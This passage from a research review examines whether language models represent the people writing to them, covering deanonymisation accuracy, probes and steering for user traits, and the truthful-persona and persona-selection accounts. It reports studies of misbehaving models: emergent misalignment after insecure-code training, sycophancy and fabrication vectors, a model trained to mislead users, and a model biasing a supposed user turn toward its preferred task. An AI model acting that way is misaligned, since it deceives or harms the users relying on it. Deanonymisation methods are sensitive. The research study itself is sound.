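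Lermen and colleagues give a more general formula, in which the two kinds of wrong answer can have different rates:

precision = π × R / (π × R + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

Here π is the share of profiles that have a match and R is the recall. W is how often the method names the wrong person when a match exists, and F is how often it names anyone when none exists. The table assumes that W and F are equal, but F could well be higher, because when a match exists the right candidate usually wins, which leaves less room for a wrong answer. The method failed to find 32% of people and gave a wrong name for about 24% of those (7.56 out of 32). If it named someone for the same share of profiles without a match, precision would be 24% instead of 47% when one profile in ten has a match.

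A user of the method can accept only its most confident answers, which raises precision but lowers recall. Lermen and colleagues measured this trade-off on the split Reddit histories by adding 5,000 profiles with no match. They used simpler versions of their method because the strongest one ranks answers by comparing profiles with one another, so its results depend on the mix of profiles. They calculated that if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, the method could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

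That figure is much less certain than it sounds. With one match per 10,000 profiles and a recall of 9%, a precision of 90% allows only one wrong answer per million profiles. The researchers had 5,000 profiles without a match, so at that level of confidence the method must have given no answer for any of them. This is impressive, but zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, precision would be between 1 and 2%. To show that the error rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million profiles without a match.

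Lermen and colleagues also argue that their high precision should carry over to real pseudonyms, because a well-calibrated method should not make more wrong guesses about ordinary people than about the people in the test. Even if that is true, precision also depends on the number of right answers. Suppose recall falls from 68% to 20% for people who hide their identity carefully, while wrong answers stay at 7.56%. Precision would fall from 90% to 73%, even if every one of these people had a match.

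## Looking inside the model for a representation of the writer

Opus 5.5 could imitate some of the people whose writing it recognised, which suggests that it stores something about them. But a model's output is only indirect evidence of what it represents internally. A chatbot may estimate a user's age without ever mentioning it, or may form an estimate only because someone asked. Researchers therefore train probes on the model's activations.

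### How a probe works

As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from 2023, each list has 5,120 numbers. To build a probe for gender, a researcher runs the model on conversations by users of known gender, records the list at one position in each conversation, and fits a weight w to each number x:

P(female) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

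The function σ converts the sum into a probability. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations not used to fit it. Fitting the probe does not change the model. The probe's weights also define a direction in activation space, which the researcher can later use to steer the model.

A high probe score means that the activations contain enough information to work out the user's gender. The model may have estimated the gender, or the activations may just retain traces of words such as "husband" or "beard", which the probe learned to associate with a gender. All the model's clues about this particular user come from the text, but it can add knowledge of what they mean.

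### The TalkTuner dashboard

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users what a chatbot seems to assume about them. The dashboard needed probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They found no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 synthetic ones. The instructions gave the imaginary user's trait and asked for a conversation that reflected it. When GPT-4 guessed the traits from the finished conversations, it agreed with the labels for 88% of ages, 93% of genders and 95% of socioeconomic levels. It could not reliably judge education unless the user stated it.

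Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B. For the *reading probes*, they added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last word. For the *control probes*, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's last message. The reading probes were right for 94 to 98% of the test conversations and the control probes for 91 to 96%. The unfinished sentence may have helped the reading probes by prompting the model to make an estimate it would not otherwise have made.

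Accuracy generally rose from early to later layers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. This is weak evidence in the case of the reading probes, which always use the activations at the same word, "is". Those activations start out the same in every conversation, so accuracy has to rise as the model moves information there from earlier words, whether that information is an estimate of gender or a set of telltale words.

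Chen and colleagues then used the probes' directions to steer the chatbot. They wrote 30 questions per trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each, pushing the activations towards, for example, "female" for one and "male" for the other. GPT-4 then had to match the answers to the traits, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. For each trait, it matched 28 to 30 of the 30 pairs correctly when the chatbot was steered with the control probes' directions, and 24 to 28 with equally large pushes along the reading probes' directions. In one surprising case, the chatbot was asked about travel to Hawaii. Without steering it suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status it said that there were no direct flights.

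In one experiment, 19 people used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. (This appears to be the experiment described in the note to *Language Models Model Us*.) After six turns, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. However, all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were in the "adult" age group and 11 were women, so a program that always answered "adult woman with a degree" would have averaged at least 82%. The probes had no information about the makeup of the sample, but a more varied group is needed to show that they can distinguish between real users. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

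Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which a wrong estimate matched the chatbot's behaviour. One man, for example, kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. Users could also change the estimates and regenerate the answers. When the same man set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day Maldives itinerary to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Seven worried about privacy, although participants generally preferred seeing the estimates to having them hidden.

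### Word counts as a floor

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of the probes' accuracy the wording alone could explain by training simple classifiers only on counts of words, word pairs and short runs of characters from the same synthetic conversations.

| Trait | Word and character counts | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
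| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four reading probes scored within the counts' margin of error, and all four control probes scored below the counts. The counts did about as well when given only the users' messages, so the clues were in what the imaginary users wrote.

Some of those clues may have been habits of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy was 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender. Classifiers trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored 0.93, 0.97 and 0.77. Training on another model's conversations therefore lowered accuracy for age and socioeconomic status but hardly changed it for gender. Accuracy for gender was lower than for the other traits in both tests, probably because Llama-2-Chat's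 conversations contained fainter clues to it.

Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is the best score that a restricted set of information can give, in this case word and character counts. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input can give, and the gap between them is the *headroom*. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

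Nobody knows the true ceiling for these conversations, so Garg set it to 1. For the gender reading probe, this gives

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

or 0.27 before rounding. For the control probe, U is slightly negative because its score is below the floor.

When the floor is this close to the maximum score, a small error in it changes U a great deal. The 95% interval for the gender floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, and U falls from 0.45 to 0 across that range. By contrast, a published probe for the locations of places around the world scored 0.91 against a floor of 0.61, and its U stays between 0.76 and 0.78 across the floor's interval. For the users' traits, comparing the raw scores, as Garg does, is safer.

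A low probe score can be just as misleading when the ceiling is low. In a statistical task where Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly, changing the data lowered a probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and U barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.82. The probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on real chats may likewise be weak because a single chat reveals little about the writer, rather than because the model fails to use what the chat reveals.

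The imaginary users wrote in ways meant to reveal their traits, so a probe would score well on these conversations whether or not the model had estimated who was writing. Garg does not conclude that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model.

### Evidence from steering

The steering results are stronger evidence of a user model than the probe scores are. Word counts can explain why a probe predicts gender accurately, but not why shifting the model's activations along particular directions changes its answers. Those directions must be connected to something that affects what the model writes.

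The direction could still represent a topic rather than the writer. The synthetic users with low socioeconomic status probably wrote more about saving money, so a push along their direction might make the chatbot write about cheap options without changing any estimate of who is asking. A large push also shows only how the direction can affect the model's output, and the model may not use it in an ordinary conversation.

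In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five open models pairs of conversations with the same outline. In one conversation of each pair, the user's messages contained cues associated with a race, gender or age group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, but never named the group. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. For cues that clearly changed the recommendations, the change was usually larger when the model's activations differed more between the two conversations, with a correlation of up to 0.87.

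They then averaged these differences to get a direction for each trait and tried to remove it from three of the models. In one test on Qwen3-8B, they subtracted five times as much as simple removal requires, which reversed the signal and made it four times its original size. This lowered the share of films associated with the user's implied race by 13 percentage points, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. The effect varied by model and trait, and removing the direction for race sometimes reduced age-related recommendations too.

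Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not distinguish a representation of the user's group from a representation of the conversation's topic. A model might recommend films about Black families after a mention of Kwanzaa only because the subjects are related.

### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

A probe that still works on texts with different wording is harder to explain by word counts. Garg found good examples in a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark, who had reported that Llama-2 models represent whether a statement is true. When trained on statements comparing two numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, their probes were 97% accurate and word counts 49%, about the same as guessing. When trained on statements about cities, both plain and negated, and tested on negated translations, the probes scored 96 to 99% and word counts 50%. The probes had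 evidently found something that the two kinds of statement share apart from their wording. (Whether it has anything to do with a truthful persona is a separate question.)

Other transfers failed. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified 7% of "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion one. A classifier based on word counts scored 0%, because the clues it had learned indicated the opposite answer in the new statements. The smaller model's probe had probably learned much the same clues. A probe with a perfect score on one dataset may therefore be detecting something other than the property it is named after.

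The closest equivalent for users' traits is an experiment by Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They trained probes on introductions that either stated the user's age, gender, race or socioeconomic status or gave no such information. They then applied the probes to conversations in which the user stated none of these but mentioned foods (such as miso soup), drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a group. In all three models tested, the probes' estimates shifted towards the stereotyped group, especially for race and gender. The gender estimate could shift even after the user had stated a different gender.

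A word counter trained on the introductions could not have linked miso soup to the group, so the models must have made the link themselves. This is better evidence than the TalkTuner accuracies, but the probes again relied on an unfinished sentence about the user's trait, so the models may have made the link only when prompted for it. Because the users were imaginary, the experiment shows which stereotypes the models apply, but not whether they infer real people's traits correctly.

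### Political directions

A linear direction can also track political stance. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three small open models to generate a statement by each of 552 American politicians, almost all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They trained a probe on each *attention head*, a component that moves information between tokens, to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on the politician's voting record. On politicians left out of training, the best heads' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. After the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation was about 0.15.

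Shuffling is too weak a control here because party membership alone could explain almost all of the result, as with the models' scores for senators. If half the politicians belong to each party and every Democrat is to the left of every Republican, scoring them by party alone gives a rank correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87. Combining the best 32 heads gave a correlation of 0.86 to 0.89.

A transfer test provides better evidence of a general left–right direction. Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining them, while the models prepared to write as each of 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' political slant. News outlets have no party label or voting record that the models could have memorized, although the models may well have learned the outlets' reputations.

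The researchers also steered the models while having them write statements on nine issues, including abortion and gun control. The harder they pushed a model to the right, the more conservative its text tended to be, with a correlation of 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. GPT-4o rated the texts, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with the average ratings from a politically balanced group of ten people.

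This is good evidence that the direction affects the politics of what a model writes. It does not show that the model works out the politics of an unknown writer, because the probes were applied to activations produced by a famous name. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025), where they gave three models unsigned statements expressing political, ethical and personal traits. The traits were easiest to tell apart in the last third of the layers. But a language model had written the statements to express those traits, so word counts alone might also tell them apart.

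### Age in a recurrent model's memory

Some newer models have *recurrent* layers, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size set of numbers and update it with each token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, published in November 2026, used 8,192 randomly chosen numbers from the 4.7 million in the memory of Qwen3.5-2B to predict the ages of SynthPAI's writers. The average error was 6.56 years, against 11.30 for always guessing the median age, and the predictions were closer than the median for 216 of the 300 writers. Predictions of sex, relationship status and education were also more accurate than always guessing the most common category.

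These baselines ignore the text, and the study reports no classifier trained on the comments themselves. It is therefore unclear whether the memory contains an estimate of the writer's age or only traces of words that older and younger characters use. Since SynthPAI's comments are meant to reflect the writers' profiles, a classifier using only word counts might do just as well. Training one on the same groups of writers would test this.

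The study swapped the recurrent memory between conversations that differed in an instruction from the user. In all 384 pairs, this made the answer required by the swapped-in instruction more likely. The study did not intervene on age, but a similar swap between writers of different ages could show whether the age information affects what the model writes.

### A test that could settle the question

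A better test would use texts by real people who reported their own traits and wrote for some other reason, as in PRISM. The researcher would train the probes and a good word-count classifier on the same texts, with no writer appearing in both the training and test sets. The researcher would also train a classifier on the word counts and activations combined, to see whether it predicts the traits better than word counts alone.

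The texts should include writers of different ages discussing the same topic. A 25-year-old asking about her grandmother's pension and a 70-year-old asking about his own use many of the same words. A probe that detects the writer's age should still distinguish them, which a probe that only detects pensions will not do. To make it even harder for the probe to rely on matching words, the researcher could train it on texts whose writers state their age and test it on texts whose writers only give clues, such as when they left school.

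If the probe beats the word counts, the next step is to ask both writers' chatbots the same unrelated question, once with the probe's direction removed at normal strength and once with a random direction of the same size removed. A user model should affect answers that have nothing to do with pensions, such as how much a chatbot explains when asked how to set up a phone. If removing the probe's direction makes the chatbots' answers to the two writers more alike and removing the random one does not, a topic is no longer a likely explanation.

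If the probe fails to beat the word counts, the researcher needs to estimate how accurately any method could predict the traits from these texts before drawing a conclusion. Having the strongest available model guess the traits from the same texts can give a rough lower limit on that accuracy. If that model also does no better than the word counts, the texts may contain too little information for the test to work.

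## Testing whether a truthful persona steers what the model says

A model's training text contains both "COVID vaccines are safe" and "COVID vaccines are deadly", and usually neither claim is labeled true or false. A model that always chose the most frequent claim would repeat any falsehood that appears more often than the truth. Yet researchers had found that a probe on a model's activations can often predict whether a statement is true. Joshi and colleagues, who published their persona hypothesis in 2023 and revised it in 2024, tried to explain how a model could learn the difference without labels.

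Joshi and colleagues propose that the model uses a truthful persona. If reliable writers share habits such as a formal tone and citing sources, the model can infer from the text so far whether one of them is writing, and continue accordingly. This is the same weighted average over types of writer, with the types now defined by reliability. It would explain why, in their example, a model gives a reason when asked why the COVID vaccine is so deadly, but answers yes when asked whether COVID vaccines are safe. A persona would also let the model generalise. If Wikipedia and the journal *Science* belong to the same persona, the model could treat Wikipedia as reliable on a topic that only *Science* has covered.

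The hypothesis is that models infer a truthful or untruthful persona and use it when they write, and that they can do this only if truthful writers in the training data have something in common. "Untruthful" here refers to plausible falsehoods that people write online, not to claims that a model makes up.

### Predicting truthfulness from the question

To test the first part, Joshi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and Alpaca, an early open chatbot. They recorded Alpaca's activations while it read each question, before it began to answer, and had another model judge whether the answer was truthful. They then trained probes on half of the questions to predict that judgement from the activations alone.

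The best probe, at layer 17, had a weighted F1 of about 65% (the average of the F1 scores for truthful and untruthful answers, weighted by how common each is). Probes on the instruction that came before every question did no better than chance, and scores rose as Alpaca read more of the question. They rose only slightly more when Alpaca had also read the finished answer.

A score of 65% is only modestly better than guessing. Alpaca was truthful on 39% of a test sample. If that holds for all the questions, a coin flip would have a weighted F1 of about 51%, and always predicting "untruthful" would be right 61% of the time. The probes were right about 70% of the time at most. In the 2023 version of the paper, the best F1 varied by topic, from 80% for history to 55% for stereotypes.

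The probe might be detecting how hard a question is for Alpaca. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained similar probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether the model would answer correctly, even on other sets of factual questions. Joshi and colleagues expect trivia questions to reveal little about a persona, because there are few popular false beliefs about the answers. So a probe that sees only the question can succeed without detecting a persona. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that activations recorded before the answer carry information both about how hard people find a question and about how often the model gets it right.

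Question difficulty can explain much of such a probe's apparent success. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), the activations looked about three times as informative when the baseline left out difficulty, although the estimation method also changed. Some signal remained on a logic task in comparisons of right and wrong answers to the same question.

That comparison would not be conclusive for TruthfulQA, because a persona inferred from the question would be the same for every answer to it. A better test would ask about each fact twice, once neutrally and once with a false assumption built in. The fact would be equally obscure both times, so difficulty alone could not explain a change in the probe's prediction. Even then, the probe might be detecting the false assumption itself. Joshi and colleagues concede that it is probably detecting the question's style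 or its false assumptions.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated facts

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. The facts were unrelated, so learning that blood type does not affect personality would not help a model judge whether one cold day disproves climate change. They also trained a version on the false answers, and two controls on ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers, including on 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, BIG-bench.

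| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, judged by a model | TruthfulQA, judged by people | BIG-bench, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training Alpaca on a quarter as many true answers worked about as well, which suggests that the model was learning to use something it already had. Alpaca also became more truthful on whole categories of TruthfulQA questions that the researchers had left out of training.

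But Alpaca may have learned a style of answering. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer. A model that learned to reject the premise would improve in every category without distinguishing truthful writers from others. The BIG-bench questions were meant to rule this out, but training on true answers raised the score there by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points on each score. The fall of 23.5 points after training on false answers is too large to be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that untruthfulness transfers to new questions than that truthfulness does.

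The trivia controls partly fit the hypothesis. Truthful and untruthful writers would answer most quiz questions the same way, so the answers reveal little about which kind of writer gave them and should make the model neither more nor less truthful. But TriviaQA lowered the score from 39.0% to 24.4%. This may be because quiz questions teach a model to answer directly, which is the wrong response to a question with a false premise.

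### A small arithmetic world

Neither experiment shows that a persona comes from the training data, which is the second part of the hypothesis. To test this, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on equations by artificial writers. Each line names the writer and gives an equation, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5". Every operator has two possible rules, and the researchers picked one at random to call true. If the true rule for "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful writer usually gives 5 and an untruthful one usually gives 1.

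In one version of this world, writers A and B mostly use the true rule for all four operators and C mostly uses the false one. In the other, A, B and C are each truthful about only two operators, and these pairs overlap little. Both worlds contain four more writers, D to G, whose equations use only the first three operators. The test is what the model predicts when one of these four writers uses the fourth operator.

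To work out what an ideal predictor would do, suppose that writers use the true rule 90% of the time for operators they are truthful about and 10% of the time for the rest. Suppose also that the predictor has seen one equation by the new writer for each of the first three operators, and assumes that every new writer behaves like A, B or C. In the second world, A is truthful about operators 1 and 2, B about 3 and 4, and C about 2 and 4.

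Take G, who used the true rule all three times. In the first world, A and B would each do this with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and C with probability 0.001. G is almost certainly like A or B, and so has about a 90% chance of using the true rule for operator 4. In the second world, the probabilities are 0.081 for A and 0.009 each for B and C, so G is most like A. But A is untruthful about operator 4:

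(0.081 × 0.1 + 0.009 × 0.9 + 0.009 × 0.9) / 0.099 ≈ 0.25

The same calculation for all four writers gives:

| New writer | Rules used for operators 1, 2, 3 | Chance of the true rule for operator 4, shared persona | Same, no shared persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | false, false, false | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| E | false, false, true | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| F | false, true, true | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| G | true, true, true | 0.90 | 0.25 |

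With a shared persona, the prediction rises with the writer's record. Without one, the most truthful writer gets the lowest score.

The trained transformers broadly behaved this way. In the first world, the probability they gave to the true answer rose from D to G. In the second, that probability followed no consistent trend, and the models tended to predict a false answer for G because G most resembled A. In a related experiment with 8 to 20 operators, probes trained on half of the operators were better at predicting truthful answers on the other half when the writers shared a persona.

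Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the model calculates both answers or only one. Just before the answers diverged, probes could recover the true answer from the activations 92 to 100% of the time and the false one 79 to 96% of the time, depending on the writer. For the answers to unrelated operators, the figures were 45 to 48% and 24 to 25%. So the model seems to calculate both answers and then choose one to suit the writer.

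These results show that a model can learn a variable about groups of writers and apply it to an operator for which it has seen no examples from a particular writer. They don't show that the variable represents truth, because the researchers assigned the label "true" at random, and swapping the two labels would leave the equations unchanged. The model learned which rules go together, and would just as readily have learned a persona for people who share the same mistakes. The artificial lines also name their writer, whereas a model trained on internet text usually has to infer who wrote it.

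### A truth feature without a persona

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a model can learn to separate true statements from false ones without any clues about who wrote them. They assumed only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that identifies the first claim in a text as false can then predict more false claims.

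Each artificial text matches two subjects with answers, such as France with Paris and Churchill with British. In 99% of texts both answers are right, and in the rest both are random. The texts contain no names or styles to learn from. A one-layer transformer memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. A probe could separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model began to lower its confidence in the second fact when the first was false. Learning this improved its predictions only slightly. With many possible answers, knowing whether a text is true reduces the prediction loss by up to 1 bit if half of the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

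Ravfogel and colleagues checked the assumption on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened. Two events marked as certainly false appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because events with that label are usually ones the article itself says did not happen, and a reporter who writes that a strike was called off has not made a false claim.

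The test on a real model is more convincing. When Llama 3 8B completed a factual sentence, it gave the right word a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Steering the model from "false" towards "true" tended to raise that probability again.

A persona could produce the same result, since someone who has just made two false claims may well make a third. The two explanations differ in whether the model links the falsehoods to a writer or to the text as a whole. Researchers could test this with a conversation between two people, one of whom keeps making false claims. If the model tracks writers, it should give a higher probability to further false claims from that person but not from the other. If the probability rises equally for both, the model may have only a general truth feature.

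### Learning which sources to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements identifying the person behind each alias. Each statement began with one of two random strings that served as source labels. Other training examples were questions about the aliases, with answers that always agreed with the first source and never with the second.

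The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without any questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the reliable source had introduced them. The difference was small but statistically significant, and grew with model size. Probes of the model's activations could not identify which source had introduced an alias, so the model probably does not recall the source when it answers. More likely, it learned more from the reliable source during training.

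When asked directly who an alias was, the model did better on statements from a source it had never seen than on those from the reliable source, which is hard to explain. On that test, it seems to have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favor the reliable one. When the researchers combined the two stages of training, the model did better on the reliable source's statements.

When sources in a prompt conflict, models also favour some kinds over others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. The sources were also invented, so the models could not rely on knowledge of real ones. Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. A person's age or gender had only a weak effect.

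Repetition reversed this ranking. When the same social media user's claim appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's, an average shift of about 30 points. Naming two users above a single copy of the claim shifted the preference by only about 6 points. Two people agreeing should count for more than one person repeating a claim, so the models were responding largely to repeated text.

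A stated track record also affects models unevenly. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source described as right 20% or 90% of the time, and measured how often they followed it. Gemma's rate rose from 1.3% with the 20% source to 58.6% with the 90% source, and Claude's rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. Qwen's stayed near 27%, whatever the prompt said about the source.

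### Steering the assistant's character

A chatbot's own persona, rather than that of an outside source, may affect its answer. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) identifies directions for three traits, "evil", sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), in two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each trait, an automated process wrote prompts that elicited it and prompts that elicited its opposite. The *persona vector* is the difference in activations between the two kinds of response.

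Adding the hallucination vector made the models invent information, and adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user. The vectors were also active before the models began to answer, and this activity predicted whether the trait would appear. In this respect they resemble Joshi and colleagues' probe, but adding the vectors also showed that they can control the output.

Anthropic also used the vectors when fine-tuning models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to maths problems. This data made the models more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. Subtracting the vectors after training reversed this but made the models less capable. Adding them during training worked better, because the models then had to change less towards these traits to fit the data, and scores on a standard knowledge test fell little or not at all.

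Joshi and colleagues excluded facts that the model makes up from their definition of untruthfulness, so hallucination is not quite what they meant by the term. The vectors came from the models' own responses, so the results show that a trait of the assistant can control what it writes, but not that the model has grouped the writers in its training data by how truthful they are.

### What role-play changes

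In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that plays someone with false beliefs starts to treat those beliefs as true. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types of person from the past. For each, they wrote false statements the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether", and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

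A truth probe scored the statements on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. In a second test, the model was shown each claim as if it had made the claim itself, then told that many experts disagree, to see whether it stood by the claim. A third test checked whether the model relied on the claim when answering a related question. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. The first used 300 answers in character. The second, Open Character Training, used a written account of the character's outlook and descriptions of the model itself in character. The third used bad medical advice to cause *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model harmful in general.

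| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the first kind of training, the model spoke convincingly as the character but usually backed down when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues report that its Darwin asserted that the aether exists, then gave up the belief while staying in character, saying that he was no physicist. This is consistent with the behavior of the arithmetic model, which had both answers available and gave the one that suited the writer.

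A model can therefore play a role without much change in what it represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the falsehoods a character would believe from those he would reject. The probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the model appears to represent what the character would say separately from what is true. This counts against any account in which the truth direction is just the truthful persona.

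The last row of the table concerns different claims from the others, so it is not directly comparable with them. Its truth score covers statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities, the kind that changed most, while the other two columns cover all 13 categories tested. The probe may also respond to plausibility, since the characters' false beliefs scored about 0.38 before any training in character, well above the average of 0 for ordinary falsehoods. Still, the scores were somewhat related to behaviour. The model defended about 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above average, compared with 7% of those that scored one below.

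### The persona selection account

Marks and colleagues extend the idea from truthfulness to everything a chatbot does. They see the assistant as one simulated character that later training refines, and they treat each training example as evidence about who that character is. Someone who adds security flaws to code without being asked is probably malicious, so a model trained to do this becomes malicious in other ways too.

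The best evidence for this comes from changing what a training example implies about its author while keeping the behaviour the same. Training a model on insecure code makes it broadly harmful, but not when the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. Writing bad code on request suggests someone who follows instructions, not someone who wants to do harm. The code is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

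Evidence also comes from models' internal representations. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o which found that a feature active on quotations from morally questionable characters also controls emergent misalignment. Another study found a direction that separates the assistant from other characters. This direction exists before the training that creates the assistant, and at that stage it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

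The account does not easily explain results that don't depend on the assistant speaking. In one experiment, the user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it prefers if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. The message broke off before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The model from which Claude was trained usually gave each side about 50% across many versions of the test. The assistant's preferences evidently affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may leak into other characters, but the result is also consistent with the model having preferences of its own.

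Another objection is that the account can explain away contrary evidence. When a chatbot says that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then says it is correct, Marks and colleagues attribute this to a model trying and failing to portray a sensible assistant. They may be right, but little could count against the account if human-like behaviour is taken as evidence for a persona and strange behaviour as a poor performance of one. They also acknowledge that current methods may find features inherited from pre-training more easily than new ones, which would make the account look better supported than it is.

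Even a complete description of the personas might not be enough to determine whether a chatbot is truthful. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who lies. Or, whenever the Olympics come up, it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case no character lies, but the user is still misled. A test of the character's honesty would miss this, because the deception comes from how the model chooses between characters.

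### Real writers, types of writer and the model's own role

The persona hypothesis does not always distinguish the user from the role the model plays. In Joshi and colleagues' vaccine example, the user already believes that the vaccine is deadly, and the model's answer follows that belief. Their probe could therefore be detecting the user's belief, the role the model is about to play, or both. Researchers could separate these by giving the same misleading question to a model playing a careful doctor and to one playing a conspiracy theorist. A variable that represents the user should stay the same across the two roles, while one that represents the model's role should change.

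The strongest evidence that a persona controls a model's answers concerns the model's own role, because researchers have changed persona vectors directly and the answers changed. For types of writer, the arithmetic experiment shows that the structure of the training data can produce a variable that controls answers, but only in small models with named writers. Schuster and colleagues' results show that the type of source affects a larger model's answers, but they don't show what happens inside the model.

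None of these experiments tests whether a model estimates a real person's reliability and uses that estimate. Such a test would need texts by real people whose past claims researchers have checked, with the names removed and the topics matched. If the model relied more on new claims from the accurate writers, and steering its estimate of a writer's reliability changed which claims it repeated, that would be good evidence that it was judging the writer.

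## Checking whether users get different answers because of how they write

A model could estimate who is writing and still give everyone the same answers. A tester can check this with a matched design, which means keeping the question the same, changing only how the user writes, and comparing the answers. For example, if two users describe the same job and qualifications, a chatbot should suggest the same starting salary whether they write "I have been" or "I been".

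A difference in answers could have several causes. The model may infer the user's group and act on it, or it may react directly to the wording without inferring anything about the writer, for instance by answering casual English in casual English. If the users also wrote about different topics, the model may be responding to the topic. Comparing prompts that say the same thing in different styles rules out topic but doesn't separate the other two explanations.

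### Dialect prejudice

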